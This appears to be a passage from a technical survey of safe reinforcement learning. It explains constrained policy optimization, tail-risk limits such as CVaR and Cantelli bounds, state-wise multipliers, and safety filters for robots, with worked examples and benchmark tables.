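The algorithm treats the expression as infinite when x is greater than m, so no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost above the limit. The bracket also restricts increases smaller than m. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, a policy with a margin of 5 can raise its predicted cost by at most 0.31 in one update, and a policy with a margin of 1 by at most 0.14. CPO's cost constraint would let either policy's predicted cost rise by the whole margin in one update, although the KL limit might prevent it.

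In the quadratic approximation, the change amounts to replacing H with:

H + (β/m) ∇J_c ∇J_cᵀ

As the margin shrinks, the second term grows and restricts any movement along the cost gradient, so the update turns to run alongside the limit instead of straight at it. This takes no more computation than CPO. It also leaves the reward objective unchanged, which avoids the permanent loss of reward that comes with a barrier penalty. As β approaches zero, the method reduces to CPO.

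If the algorithm knew every cost exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never exceed the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues also proved that, with infinitely small steps and a policy class that can represent every policy, the policy stays safe and converges to the constrained optimum. With estimated costs and steps of normal size, the worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's with a somewhat smaller δ, so it remains very loose.

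The working version can therefore still leave the safe set. When it does, it reduces cost alone, as CPO's recovery step does, but continues until the cost falls to 80 per cent of the limit before maximising reward again. This prevents the algorithm from switching back and forth at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared ten algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. They measured safety during training by cost regret, which adds up the amounts by which successive policies exceeded the limit. Policies below the limit do not reduce the total. The table shows the results for a running task and a navigation task.

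| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost regret | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2,824 | 1,142 | 20.4 | 2,532 |
| PCPO | 1,228 | 81 | 18.8 | 2,674 |
| FOCOPS | 2,998 | 3,473 | 17.6 | 5,918 |
| CUP | 2,917 | 4,720 | 22.4 | 11,716 |
| P3O (penalty) | 3,020 | 228 | 5.7 | 1,215 |
| C-TRPO | 2,834 | 105 | 20.9 | 2,460 |

C-TRPO's advantage over CPO depends heavily on the task. Its cost regret was 91 per cent lower on HalfCheetah, 82 per cent lower on Ant and 70 per cent lower on Hopper, with almost the same reward. On PointGoal and on PointPush, a pushing task, it was only 3 per cent lower. C-TRPO had slightly higher cost regret than CPO on CarButton, a navigation task, and also finished with a higher cost (36.8 against 33.5). Its cost regret was also higher on the humanoid (186 against 117), though both figures are small.

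The penalty method P3O was safer than C-TRPO on some of the running tasks. On Ant, it earned slightly more reward and had a cost regret of 11, compared with 244 for C-TRPO. But on navigation tasks, it achieved its low regret by earning very little reward. C-TRPO was more consistent across running and navigation tasks.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the modified trust region, since C-TRPO without the 80 per cent rule still had lower cost regret than CPO with it. When the researchers added noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on Ant, reward fell slightly and regret rose with the amount of noise, so C-TRPO still needs a good cost critic.

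When the cost limit is zero, a policy with any appreciable cost usually cannot reach a predicted cost of zero in one update, so CPO takes recovery steps and learns nothing about the task. C-TRPO also has no margin below the limit to work with. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) instead requires each update to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available. It mixes the reward and cost directions to meet this requirement and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward, so the agent can keep learning the task while it is still unsafe.

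### Solving first and copying afterwards

CPO and its direct successors need a new batch of data for every update because their cost prediction depends on states from the current policy. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that such methods use data inefficiently, but defends them as a basis for theory and as strong baselines. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses CPO and C-TRPO as baselines.

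*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced CVPO, which learns from stored experience instead. Like FOCOPS, it solves for action probabilities before it trains the network. In each state from the stored data, it samples several actions and uses critics to estimate their future reward and cost. It then finds the probabilities for these actions that maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within the limit and the KL divergence from the current policy within a bound. This problem is convex, so the algorithm can solve it reliably, without CPO's approximations in the space of network weights. The solution has the same exponential form as in FOCOPS, with the critics' values in place of the advantages.

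The network then learns to reproduce these probabilities by supervised learning, within its own trust region. This step can make the policy less safe than the solution, because the cost limit applies to the calculated probabilities and not to the network's approximation of them. For example, if the solution passes a pillar on either side with equal probability, a network that can only output normal distributions cannot copy it safely.

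In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) keep the two stages but relax the first, so that the calculated probabilities need only move closer to the set of feasible policies rather than meet the limit at once. If each update removed 10 per cent of the remaining excess, for example, an excess of 100 would fall below 1 after 44 updates. They prove that these incremental improvements converge to the safe set. They also report more stable training, particularly early on, when the agent has learned little about where the limits lie. Even the simplest algorithm based on the theory matched or outperformed highly tuned baselines.

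SafeMPO thus drops CPO's aim of keeping every policy within the limit so that it can make steady progress from an unsafe start. This trade-off suits an agent that begins with a random network in a simulator.

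## Limiting the worst episodes and every single step

The algorithms in the last two sections limit the average cost of an episode, which allows a minority of episodes to go far over the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues measured this in *Sauté RL* (2022) on a simplified Safety Gym task. The Car robot starts at a random position and drives to a goal next to a fixed unsafe region. Each step inside the region costs 1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The table describes the episodes during training, and its last two cost columns give the costs that 90 and 99 per cent of episodes did not exceed.

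| Method | Average cost | 90% level | 99% level | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| TRPO with learned multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| TRPO with CVaR limit | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The paper gives a limit of 20 for the Point robot and none for Car. Sootla and colleagues set their limits to the average cost of the unconstrained policy, which for Car is also about 20. CPO and both multiplier methods meet that limit on average, but about one episode in ten has a cost of 48 or more. The PID multiplier method has the lowest average cost of the three but the highest 99 per cent level.

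This test is somewhat unfair to the average-cost methods, because a limit equal to the unconstrained average gives them almost nothing to correct. But the same problem occurs when the limit does require correction. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a policy on the standard Car Goal task with an average cost limit of 25. Its cost averaged 24.4, but 36 per cent of episodes exceeded 25, and those episodes averaged 46.

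This can happen even without randomness in the environment. In a deterministic task where the agent balances a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that CPO and the multiplier method prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

An ordinary policy cannot become more careful as its costs mount up, because it does not know what it has already spent. Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") gives it that information by changing the environment and leaving the learning algorithm alone:

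1. Start each episode with a full budget, z = 1.
2. After each step with cost c, update the budget: z ← (z − c/d)/γ.
3. Give z to the policy and the critic as part of the state.
4. Pay the normal reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, replace the reward with a large penalty, −n, for the rest of the episode.

The update divides by γ to account for discounting, which enlarges the remaining budget instead of shrinking later costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for the budget in their experiments, so z was the fraction of the budget left. This seems wise, given that Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that a discounted budget worked much worse in their own method, partly because it inflates early costs. With γ = 0.99, the update magnifies a cost about 150 times over the next 500 steps.

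The delivery robot shows how much this memory helps. Suppose again that it makes 20 trips a day and is allowed one collision a day. A robot that knows its remaining budget can take the fast route until it has a collision, then the slow route for the rest of the day. It averages 4.9 fast trips a day and earns 6.99 per trip, almost as much as the 7 earned by the robot that tosses a coin before each trip. The coin-tossing robot averages 2.9 collisions on its worst tenth of days. The robot that tracks its budget never has more than one, but it has that one on 99 per cent of days, because a hard budget limits the harm in an episode without giving the agent a reason to stay below the limit.

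Because the limit enters only through the budget, one policy can work for several limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with limits drawn at random between 5 and 100. At limits of 40 and 80, it kept to the budget more reliably than a policy trained only with a limit of 60. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the same budget update to text generation (see "Language models trained with a learned cost").

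### What "almost surely" assumes

Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe "almost surely", which means with probability 1. Their theorem proves this under the assumptions that the penalty is infinite, the policy is exactly optimal, and some policy exists that never exceeds the safety limit. The working algorithm uses a finite penalty and an approximate policy, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

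A finite penalty deters only breaches that are likely enough. Suppose the delivery robot has no budget left on the last trip of the day. With a penalty of n, the fast route is worth 8 − 0.2n on average and the slow route 6, so any n above 10 keeps the robot on the slow route. If the risk of a collision were 1 in 1,000, n would have to exceed 3,990. A very large n can also fail. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

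Some Sauté episodes on Car Goal also went over the limit. At most 1 per cent of episodes had any cost, so an average of 0.22 means that those episodes had a cost of about 22 each. On an easier pendulum task, all 500 test episodes stayed within budget, which is still compatible with a breach rate of up to 0.6 per cent. The method also does not prevent violations during training, as its inventors acknowledge.

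If no policy can meet the budget, every policy gets an infinite penalty in theory and the theorem does not apply. In practice, the reward stays at −n after a breach whatever the agent does, so the agent has no incentive to limit further damage or finish the task. Sootla and colleagues avoided this case by fixing the position of the unsafe region, because random placement can create tasks that no policy can solve safely.

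Later work examines which budgets are achievable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines feasibility for pairs of state and remaining budget, so a robot's position close to a hazard may be feasible with a budget of 10 but infeasible with 2. The starting budget can then depend on where the episode begins. Castellano and colleagues characterised the minimum budget for one class of problems in 2022, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

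### Penalising the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires object to the flat penalty because it treats a cost of 26 and a cost of 260 as equally bad when the limit is 25. Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), limits the average excess instead:

E[ max(0, C − b) ] ≤ ε

Here C is the total cost of an episode, b is the budget and ε is a small tolerance. Episodes below the budget count as zero, so they cannot offset episodes above it as they would in an ordinary average. Without the tolerance, the constraint would have no slack and its multiplier could never fall, as happens when the cost limit is zero.

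The policy again takes the budget and the cost so far as inputs. UCP uses separate critics for reward and cost. During training, it draws starting budgets at random from 0 to 30 and learns a separate multiplier for each of a range of starting budgets. The table compares four versions on Car Goal with a budget of 25.

| Constraint and training | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
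|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, policy does not see budget | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

With random budgets, constraining excess cost instead of average cost reduced the average excess from about 7.6 to 0.6 per episode and lowered the reward by only 2 per cent. Training for a single budget almost eliminated breaches but reduced the reward further. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say the method's main limitation is its lack of theoretical analysis.

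### Averaging the worst episodes

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) allows some breaches but takes their size into account. Suppose that out of ten episodes, eight have a cost of 5, one has a cost of 30 and one has a cost of 80. The average is 15, which satisfies a limit of 25 on the average cost. The worst fifth of episodes average 55, so the policy violates a CVaR limit of 25 on that fifth. The policy would satisfy a chance constraint that lets a fifth of episodes exceed 25, even if the last episode had a cost of 8,000. In finance, a chance constraint of this kind is a limit on value at risk, the level that only a stated share of outcomes exceeds.

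A standard formula turns CVaR for the worst share α into a minimisation over a threshold η:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / α ]

In the example, α = 0.2. With η = 5, the average excess is 10, and 5 + 10/0.2 = 55. For a fixed η, the average excess is the same kind that UCP limits, so an agent that tracks its cost so far can handle it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

However, the agent cannot apply CVaR one step at a time. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 10. The worst tenth of outcomes at each step average 10, and adding the two steps gives 20. But both steps incur the cost in only 1 per cent of episodes, so the worst tenth of episodes average a total of 11.

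Estimating the tail also takes a lot of data. In a batch of 500 episodes, the worst 1 per cent is five episodes, and a simple policy gradient for CVaR uses only those. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a gradient that uses all the episodes, so that less data is wasted.

A distributional cost critic makes better use of the data. It predicts several quantiles of the future cost, while an ordinary cost critic predicts only the average. With ten outputs, the quantiles would be the costs that 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent of outcomes do not exceed. To train the 95 per cent output, the algorithm weights each underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the output up until only 5 per cent of outcomes lie above it. The training targets combine the observed cost with the quantiles predicted for the next state, so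 the critic can learn from every step, not just the worst episodes. Averaging the top two outputs estimates the CVaR for the worst fifth. In the ten-episode example, ideal outputs would be eight 5s, a 30 and an 80, and the top two again average 55.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines such a critic with a multiplier that responds to the CVaR of episode costs. The method had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety Gymnasium tasks. Critics of this kind still extrapolate in the far tail, where they have few training examples.

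### A tail limit inside a trust region

CPO predicts a new policy's average cost from the current policy's data. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, extend this to CVaR by assuming that episode costs follow a normal distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

CVaR = μ + k σ

The factor k is 1.40 for the worst fifth of episodes and 1.65 for the worst eighth, the share that Kim and Oh used. TRC trains one critic for the cost and another for its square, which together give σ. It predicts how both change under a new policy and adds the resulting CVaR limit to CPO's update. Like CPO, it leaves out the allowance for prediction error. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) obtains the same two quantities from a distributional critic, by averaging its quantiles and their squares.

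In Safety Gym, Kim and Oh set a CVaR limit of 0.025 violations per step. With the Point robot, TRC averaged 0.003 violations per step and had a CVaR of 0.017, while CPO averaged 0.020 and had a CVaR of 0.058. They also transferred the policies from a simulator to a real wheeled robot without further training. The robot hit nothing in ten runs with TRC, but hit an obstacle in four with CPO. It also avoided collisions with WCSAC, but its total reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26 per cent, so the TRC result is encouraging but not strong evidence of safety.

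The formula can be inaccurate because it assumes that costs are normally distributed, and costs often have a long upper tail. The ten-episode example has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 22.9, so the formula gives a CVaR of 47 instead of the actual 55. Kim and Oh used the same formula to calculate the CVaR figures in their results, so their evaluation could not reveal this error.

### A bound from the mean and variance

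Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid assuming any particular distribution. Their variant of CPO, called Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit ℓ. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), if μ is below ℓ

To keep this probability at or below ε, it is enough that:

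μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

This has the same form as TRC's constraint but a larger factor, which is 4.36 for ε = 5 per cent. If the standard deviation is 10 and the limit 25, the mean would have to be −18.6 or lower, which is impossible when costs cannot be negative. Under a normal distribution, a mean of 8.6 would be enough. No bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter for costs of either sign, but safety costs are usually non-negative, and the inequality does not use this fact. For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality guarantees the 5 per cent limit for any mean up to 1.25, whatever the standard deviation.

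In return, the constraint is easier to estimate. Tangri and Calliess show that the noise in a direct count of breaches grows relative to the quantity being estimated as breaches become rarer. CVaR estimates have the same problem as ε shrinks. The mean and variance are estimated using every episode with a non-zero cost, so their relative noise depends on how common such episodes are, not on ε. The advantage disappears only if the share of such episodes is no larger than ε.

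CPO requires quantities that add up step by step, but the squares of the step costs do not add up to the square of the total. Canary therefore tracks the cost so far, y, and assigns the value c² + 2yc to a step with cost c. If an episode has costs of 1 and then 2, the values are 1 and 4 + 4, which add up to 9, the square of the total. When one update cannot satisfy both the mean limit and the Cantelli constraint, Canary first brings the mean within the limit, then reduces the Cantelli violation, and optimizes reward only after that.

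Tangri and Calliess ran each method 30 times on three tasks, allowing 2 per cent of episodes to exceed the limit. EcoAnt limits a walking robot's energy use, PointGoal is a navigation task and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery tiles. For CPO, each episode over the limit had a cost of 1. The table covers the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over limit | Runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
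|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPO with CVaR limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPO with CVaR limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPO with CVaR limit | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

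Canary had the fewest breaches in every task but also gave up the most reward of these three methods. On PointGoal, the CVaR version was equally reliable and earned more reward.

At ε = 2 per cent, Cantelli's inequality requires a gap of seven standard deviations between the mean and the limit. The typical run reached 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and no run on either task reached seven. Most runs still met the 2 per cent limit on breaches, because the bound is so conservative. A normal distribution can badly underestimate the risk of a breach. For the typical gap on EcoAnt, it would predict a breach about once in a billion episodes, but the true rate was some two million times higher.

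### A separate price for every state

A limit on the average over all starting states lets an agent be dangerous from some of them if it is safe enough from others, as the delivery robot with a second, collision-free depot was. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) instead limits the expected future cost from each state separately, except for states where no policy can meet the limit. If the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, this bans all unsafe steps.

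Each state then needs its own multiplier. It would still be 20 at the first depot, and it would be zero at the second. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a neural network computes the multiplier λ(s) from the state. The algorithm trains this network to raise λ(s) where the predicted cost exceeds the limit and lower it elsewhere.

Training such a network is often unstable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each multiplier lags behind the policy, just as a single multiplier does, and that the network spreads the resulting errors between states. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. When the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and the network may stop assigning it a high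 multiplier. A gradient step on the network's weights also does not change each multiplier by the intended amount.

Their remedy, ALaM, has two parts. The first is a quadratic penalty. If F(s) is the amount by which the predicted cost from state s exceeds the limit, the policy pays:

λ(s) F(s) + (ρ/2) F(s)²

The marginal penalty on cost is therefore λ(s) + ρF(s), which rises as soon as a violation appears. Below the limit, this formula applies only until the marginal penalty falls to zero. The second part is a target for each multiplier, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)). The network learns to match these targets by supervised regression in several small steps, and the algorithm updates the policy more often than the multipliers.

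For the original delivery robot with one depot, the quadratic term stops the cycling that occurs with the classical method. With ρ = 20, the same step size as before, λ rises by 3 per update until it reaches 18. The robot's best response is then to take the fast route on 75 per cent of trips, instead of all or none. That exceeds the limit by 0.1, so the next update adds 2 and brings λ to 20. The best response is now 25 per cent, and neither value changes after that.

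Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the best combination of high reward and low cost. The plain multiplier network oscillated strongly, and replacing ALaM's regression with gradient steps brought back some of the oscillation. PID control and a quadratic penalty with a single multiplier also reduced oscillation, but often lowered reward. In a navigation task, ALaM's multipliers grew around obstacles as the robot's speed increased, which makes sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

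The convergence proof for ALaM assumes that reward is concave and future cost convex in the policy, which is rarely true of neural networks. In the experiments, the researchers also raised the limit on expected future cost from zero to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. A policy could meet that limit with a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe step, so they tested a limit on average cost from each state rather than a ban on unsafe steps.

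## Correcting an action before it is carried out

Training makes unsafe actions less likely, but a trained policy can still propose one. A safety filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the robot's motors and replaces only those that are unsafe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical filter into three parts: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over.

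The monitor usually has to look further than the next step. The vehicle from the section on planning needs 0.375 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so if it is heading for a wall at that speed and is already closer than that, it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) accounts for such states by defining a perfect filter in terms of the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. The filter blocks any action that could take the system out of this set and allows every other action. Practical filters approximate this ideal, and they differ in how much the designer must know beforehand.

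### The safety layer: a linear check one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, predict how a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall, will respond to an action a:

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

A small neural network computes the sensitivity g(s) from the current state. If the prediction is above the limit C, the safety layer moves the action by the shortest distance that brings it back to the limit:

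- λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))
- safe action = a − λg

Suppose the sensitivity is (1, 0), the current value is 0.8, the limit is 1 and the policy proposes (0.5, 0.3). The predicted value is 1.3, so λ is 0.3 and the layer returns (0.2, 0.3). It does not change the second component because that component has no effect on the constraint.

The designer needs only records of states, actions and what followed, not equations of motion. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a network with ten hidden neurons was enough. The variety of the data mattered more than the accuracy of the fit. When they repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the network predicted better but the safety layer worked less well.

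Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Agents with the layer never broke a constraint in ten runs of each task. Penalising the agent for coming near a wall still led to violations at all six margins they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept ending their episodes at a wall. The count of violations excludes the random episodes used to train the layer, which could end in a violation. They say that in a real plant, stricter limits would apply during this phase and a conservative controller would take over when the agent reached them.

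The layer does not guarantee safety in the real system. Its linear model may be wrong and predicts only one step ahead, so the tests needed a buffer. For example, the ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer began correcting actions at 0.1 and 0.9.

The formula also assumes that an action needs correcting for only one constraint at a time. Suppose the robot in the example is near a second wall, with sensitivity (0, 1), a current value of 0.9 and a limit of 1. The proposed action would exceed this limit by 0.2. The layer corrects the action only for the constraint with the larger λ, so it still returns (0.2, 0.3), which breaks the second limit. A general solver for quadratic programs would return (0.2, 0.1).

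### Barrier functions: slowing the approach

A control barrier function, h, is at least zero in the states that the designer accepts as safe and negative elsewhere. The filter allows an action only if:

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now)

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. After n steps, h is at least (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. A small α makes the system slow down early. With α = 1, the condition only requires h(next) to be at least zero. If h is the gap between the measured quantity and its limit, this is the same condition that the safety layer checks.

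The vehicle's barrier function h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The distance alone is not valid, because it can be positive when it is too late to brake. At full speed and 0.5 metres from the wall, h is 0.125. Driving on for one step of 0.02 seconds would lower it to 0.095. With α = 0.1, h must stay above 0.1125, so the filter makes the vehicle brake at about 1.7 metres per second squared, a little over half its full braking power. With α = 0.5, the filter lets the vehicle drive on for now.

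The guarantee holds if every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one available action that satisfies the condition, and if the model predicts the next state correctly. If the designer knows how large the disturbances can be, the condition can allow for the worst of them. Checking is fast when the action enters the equations of motion linearly, because finding the nearest acceptable action is then a quadratic program. The hard part is finding h. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the work of constructing it can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make it harder still. (Planners such as PECTS use learned functions of this kind to check whole plans.)

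### Predictive filters: always keep a way out

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the safe states. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that meets three conditions:

- The first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal.
- Every predicted state satisfies the constraints.
- The last state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

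For the vehicle, the terminal set can be the states in which it is standing still, so the horizon must be long enough for it to stop completely. At 0.5 metres from the wall, the filter lets the vehicle drive on because it could still stop afterwards, and then allows three more such steps. At 0.38 metres, one more step at full speed would leave too little room to stop, so the vehicle has to brake hard and stops within half a centimetre of the wall. A barrier function with a small α would have slowed it down earlier.

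If the search fails at some step, the robot continues with the last plan that worked, which still leads to the terminal set. The system therefore stays safe indefinitely once it has one valid plan, provided that the model is right. A robust version replaces each predicted state with the set of all states that the model's error could lead to, and requires the whole set to satisfy the constraints. The designer needs a dynamics model, a bound on its error, and a terminal set with its controller. Standing still is a poor terminal set on a motorway, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move. (Backup plans under learned dynamics belong to "Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown".)

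### Shields and reachability: working out the safe states in advance

With a small discrete model, a program can compute the safe set exactly. It starts with every state that is not a failure. It then removes each state in which every action could lead to a failure or to a state already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Suppose a robot moves towards a wall on a grid at up to 3 cells per step, and can change its speed by 1 before each move. The first round removes the states with speed 2 and no free cells ahead, and those with speed 3 and at most one free cell, because the robot would hit the wall even if it braked. The second round removes the state with speed 3 and two free cells, because braking to speed 2 uses up both cells and leads to a state removed in the first round. The third round removes nothing. At each step, a shield then allows only actions that lead to the remaining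 states.

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues built an early shield for reinforcement learning. Its safety rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen. The agent ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The shield prevents every violation of the rules if its model of the environment includes every possible transition. It does not need the exact probabilities of those transitions. The method only works for small state spaces because the shield is computed in advance, and that computation grows quickly with the number of states.

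Hamilton–Jacobi reachability applies the same idea to continuous states. For each state, it calculates the smallest safety margin that would occur under the best controller and the worst disturbance, and it treats the state as lost if that margin is negative. Krasowski and colleagues put the method's practical limit at four state variables, and Oh and colleagues at six. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million cells for four variables and a trillion for six. Set-based reachability instead encloses all reachable states in simple shapes. For most shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the method cannot represent every safe set, so it may reject safe actions.

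### Spreading a cost budget over single decisions

All four checks enforce a ban. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) shows how to check a limit on expected total cost one decision at a time. The method starts from a policy known to meet the limit and divides the unused part of the limit among the steps. At each step, the check allows any action probabilities whose expected cost stays within that step's allowance. For the delivery robot, splitting the daily limit evenly over 20 trips gives the earlier limit of 0.05 per trip. In less uniform problems, an even split may exclude the best policy.

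### Nearest action, backup or mask

If a check finds a proposed action unsafe, the filter can change it by projection or replacement. Projection chooses the nearest safe action, as the safety layer does. Replacement uses a backup controller or picks a safe action at random. Masking works earlier, by letting the policy choose only among safe actions. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, masking raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

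Continuous masking is cruder. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that scales the whole action range down to fit the safe range. If steering normally runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A proposal of 0.3 becomes 0.12, even though it was already safe.

Projection makes the smallest possible correction to each unsafe action, but it places the corrected action on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors could make the projection problem unsolvable. They also cite Jaime Fisac and colleagues, who argue that moving as far as possible from danger works better in uncertain real environments than making the smallest correction.

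### What the agent learns from a corrected action

Suppose the policy proposes action a, the filter replaces it with b, and the robot carries out b and receives a reward. The learning algorithm can store either a or b with that reward. Storing a treats the filter as part of the environment and suits methods such as PPO, which need data from the current policy. Storing b records what the robot did, but the policy did not choose that action. Off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience, can use such data more easily.

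Oh and colleagues proved that training with a perfect filter does not lower the highest reward a safe policy can achieve. Any policy that acts through the filter is safe, so it cannot achieve a higher reward than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only actions that the filter lets through, so the filter does not reduce its reward. The result requires every episode to start in the safe set and the same filter to remain in place after training. It does not cover how fast the agent learns.

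Training this way does little to stop a policy from proposing unsafe actions, because the policy is never trained on their consequences. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a simulated drone came to rely on a predictive filter. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. During training, they penalized each correction in proportion to its squared size. The table shows the average return after training, out of a possible 250.

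| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 10 or more, the drone could fly almost as well without the filter, but it still broke some constraints. A penalty therefore makes the policy rely less on the filter, but the filter is still needed.

Adding a filter only after training can also reduce performance. A drone trained without a filter or penalty scored 222.1 on its own but 200.2 once a filter was added. It kept pushing against the limits and the filter kept correcting it, which made its movements jerky.

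Filtering cut the share of training steps with a violation from 83 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Some violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so the filter could always find a solution. They also used the filter to choose safe starting states. Each training step took about five times as long, but the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200.

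### The benchmark of provably safe methods

To compare projection, replacement and masking fairly, Krasowski and colleagues gave all three the same safe set, which they had computed in advance for known dynamics and bounded disturbances. They used two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times per configuration. No filtered agent violated a constraint, which is consistent with the proofs.

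The table shows the average reward on the quadrotor task after training, for algorithms that stored the proposed action and received no penalty for corrections. Values closer to zero are better. "Replacement" here means substituting a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
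| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.90 |

Each correction method did best in one row. Replacement had the best average over the five algorithms during training, and it also intervened less. With SAC, another algorithm that learns from stored experience, the filter changed 5 per cent of actions under replacement and 52 per cent under projection.

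When continuous PPO stored the corrected action under replacement, its reward fell from −0.39 to −0.43 and the share of its actions that the filter altered rose from 23 to 86 per cent. Storing the corrected action made almost no difference for TD3, which can use data from other policies. Storing the proposed action and penalising corrections worked best on average. For continuous PPO, this raised the reward to −0.28 and cut interventions to 10 per cent.

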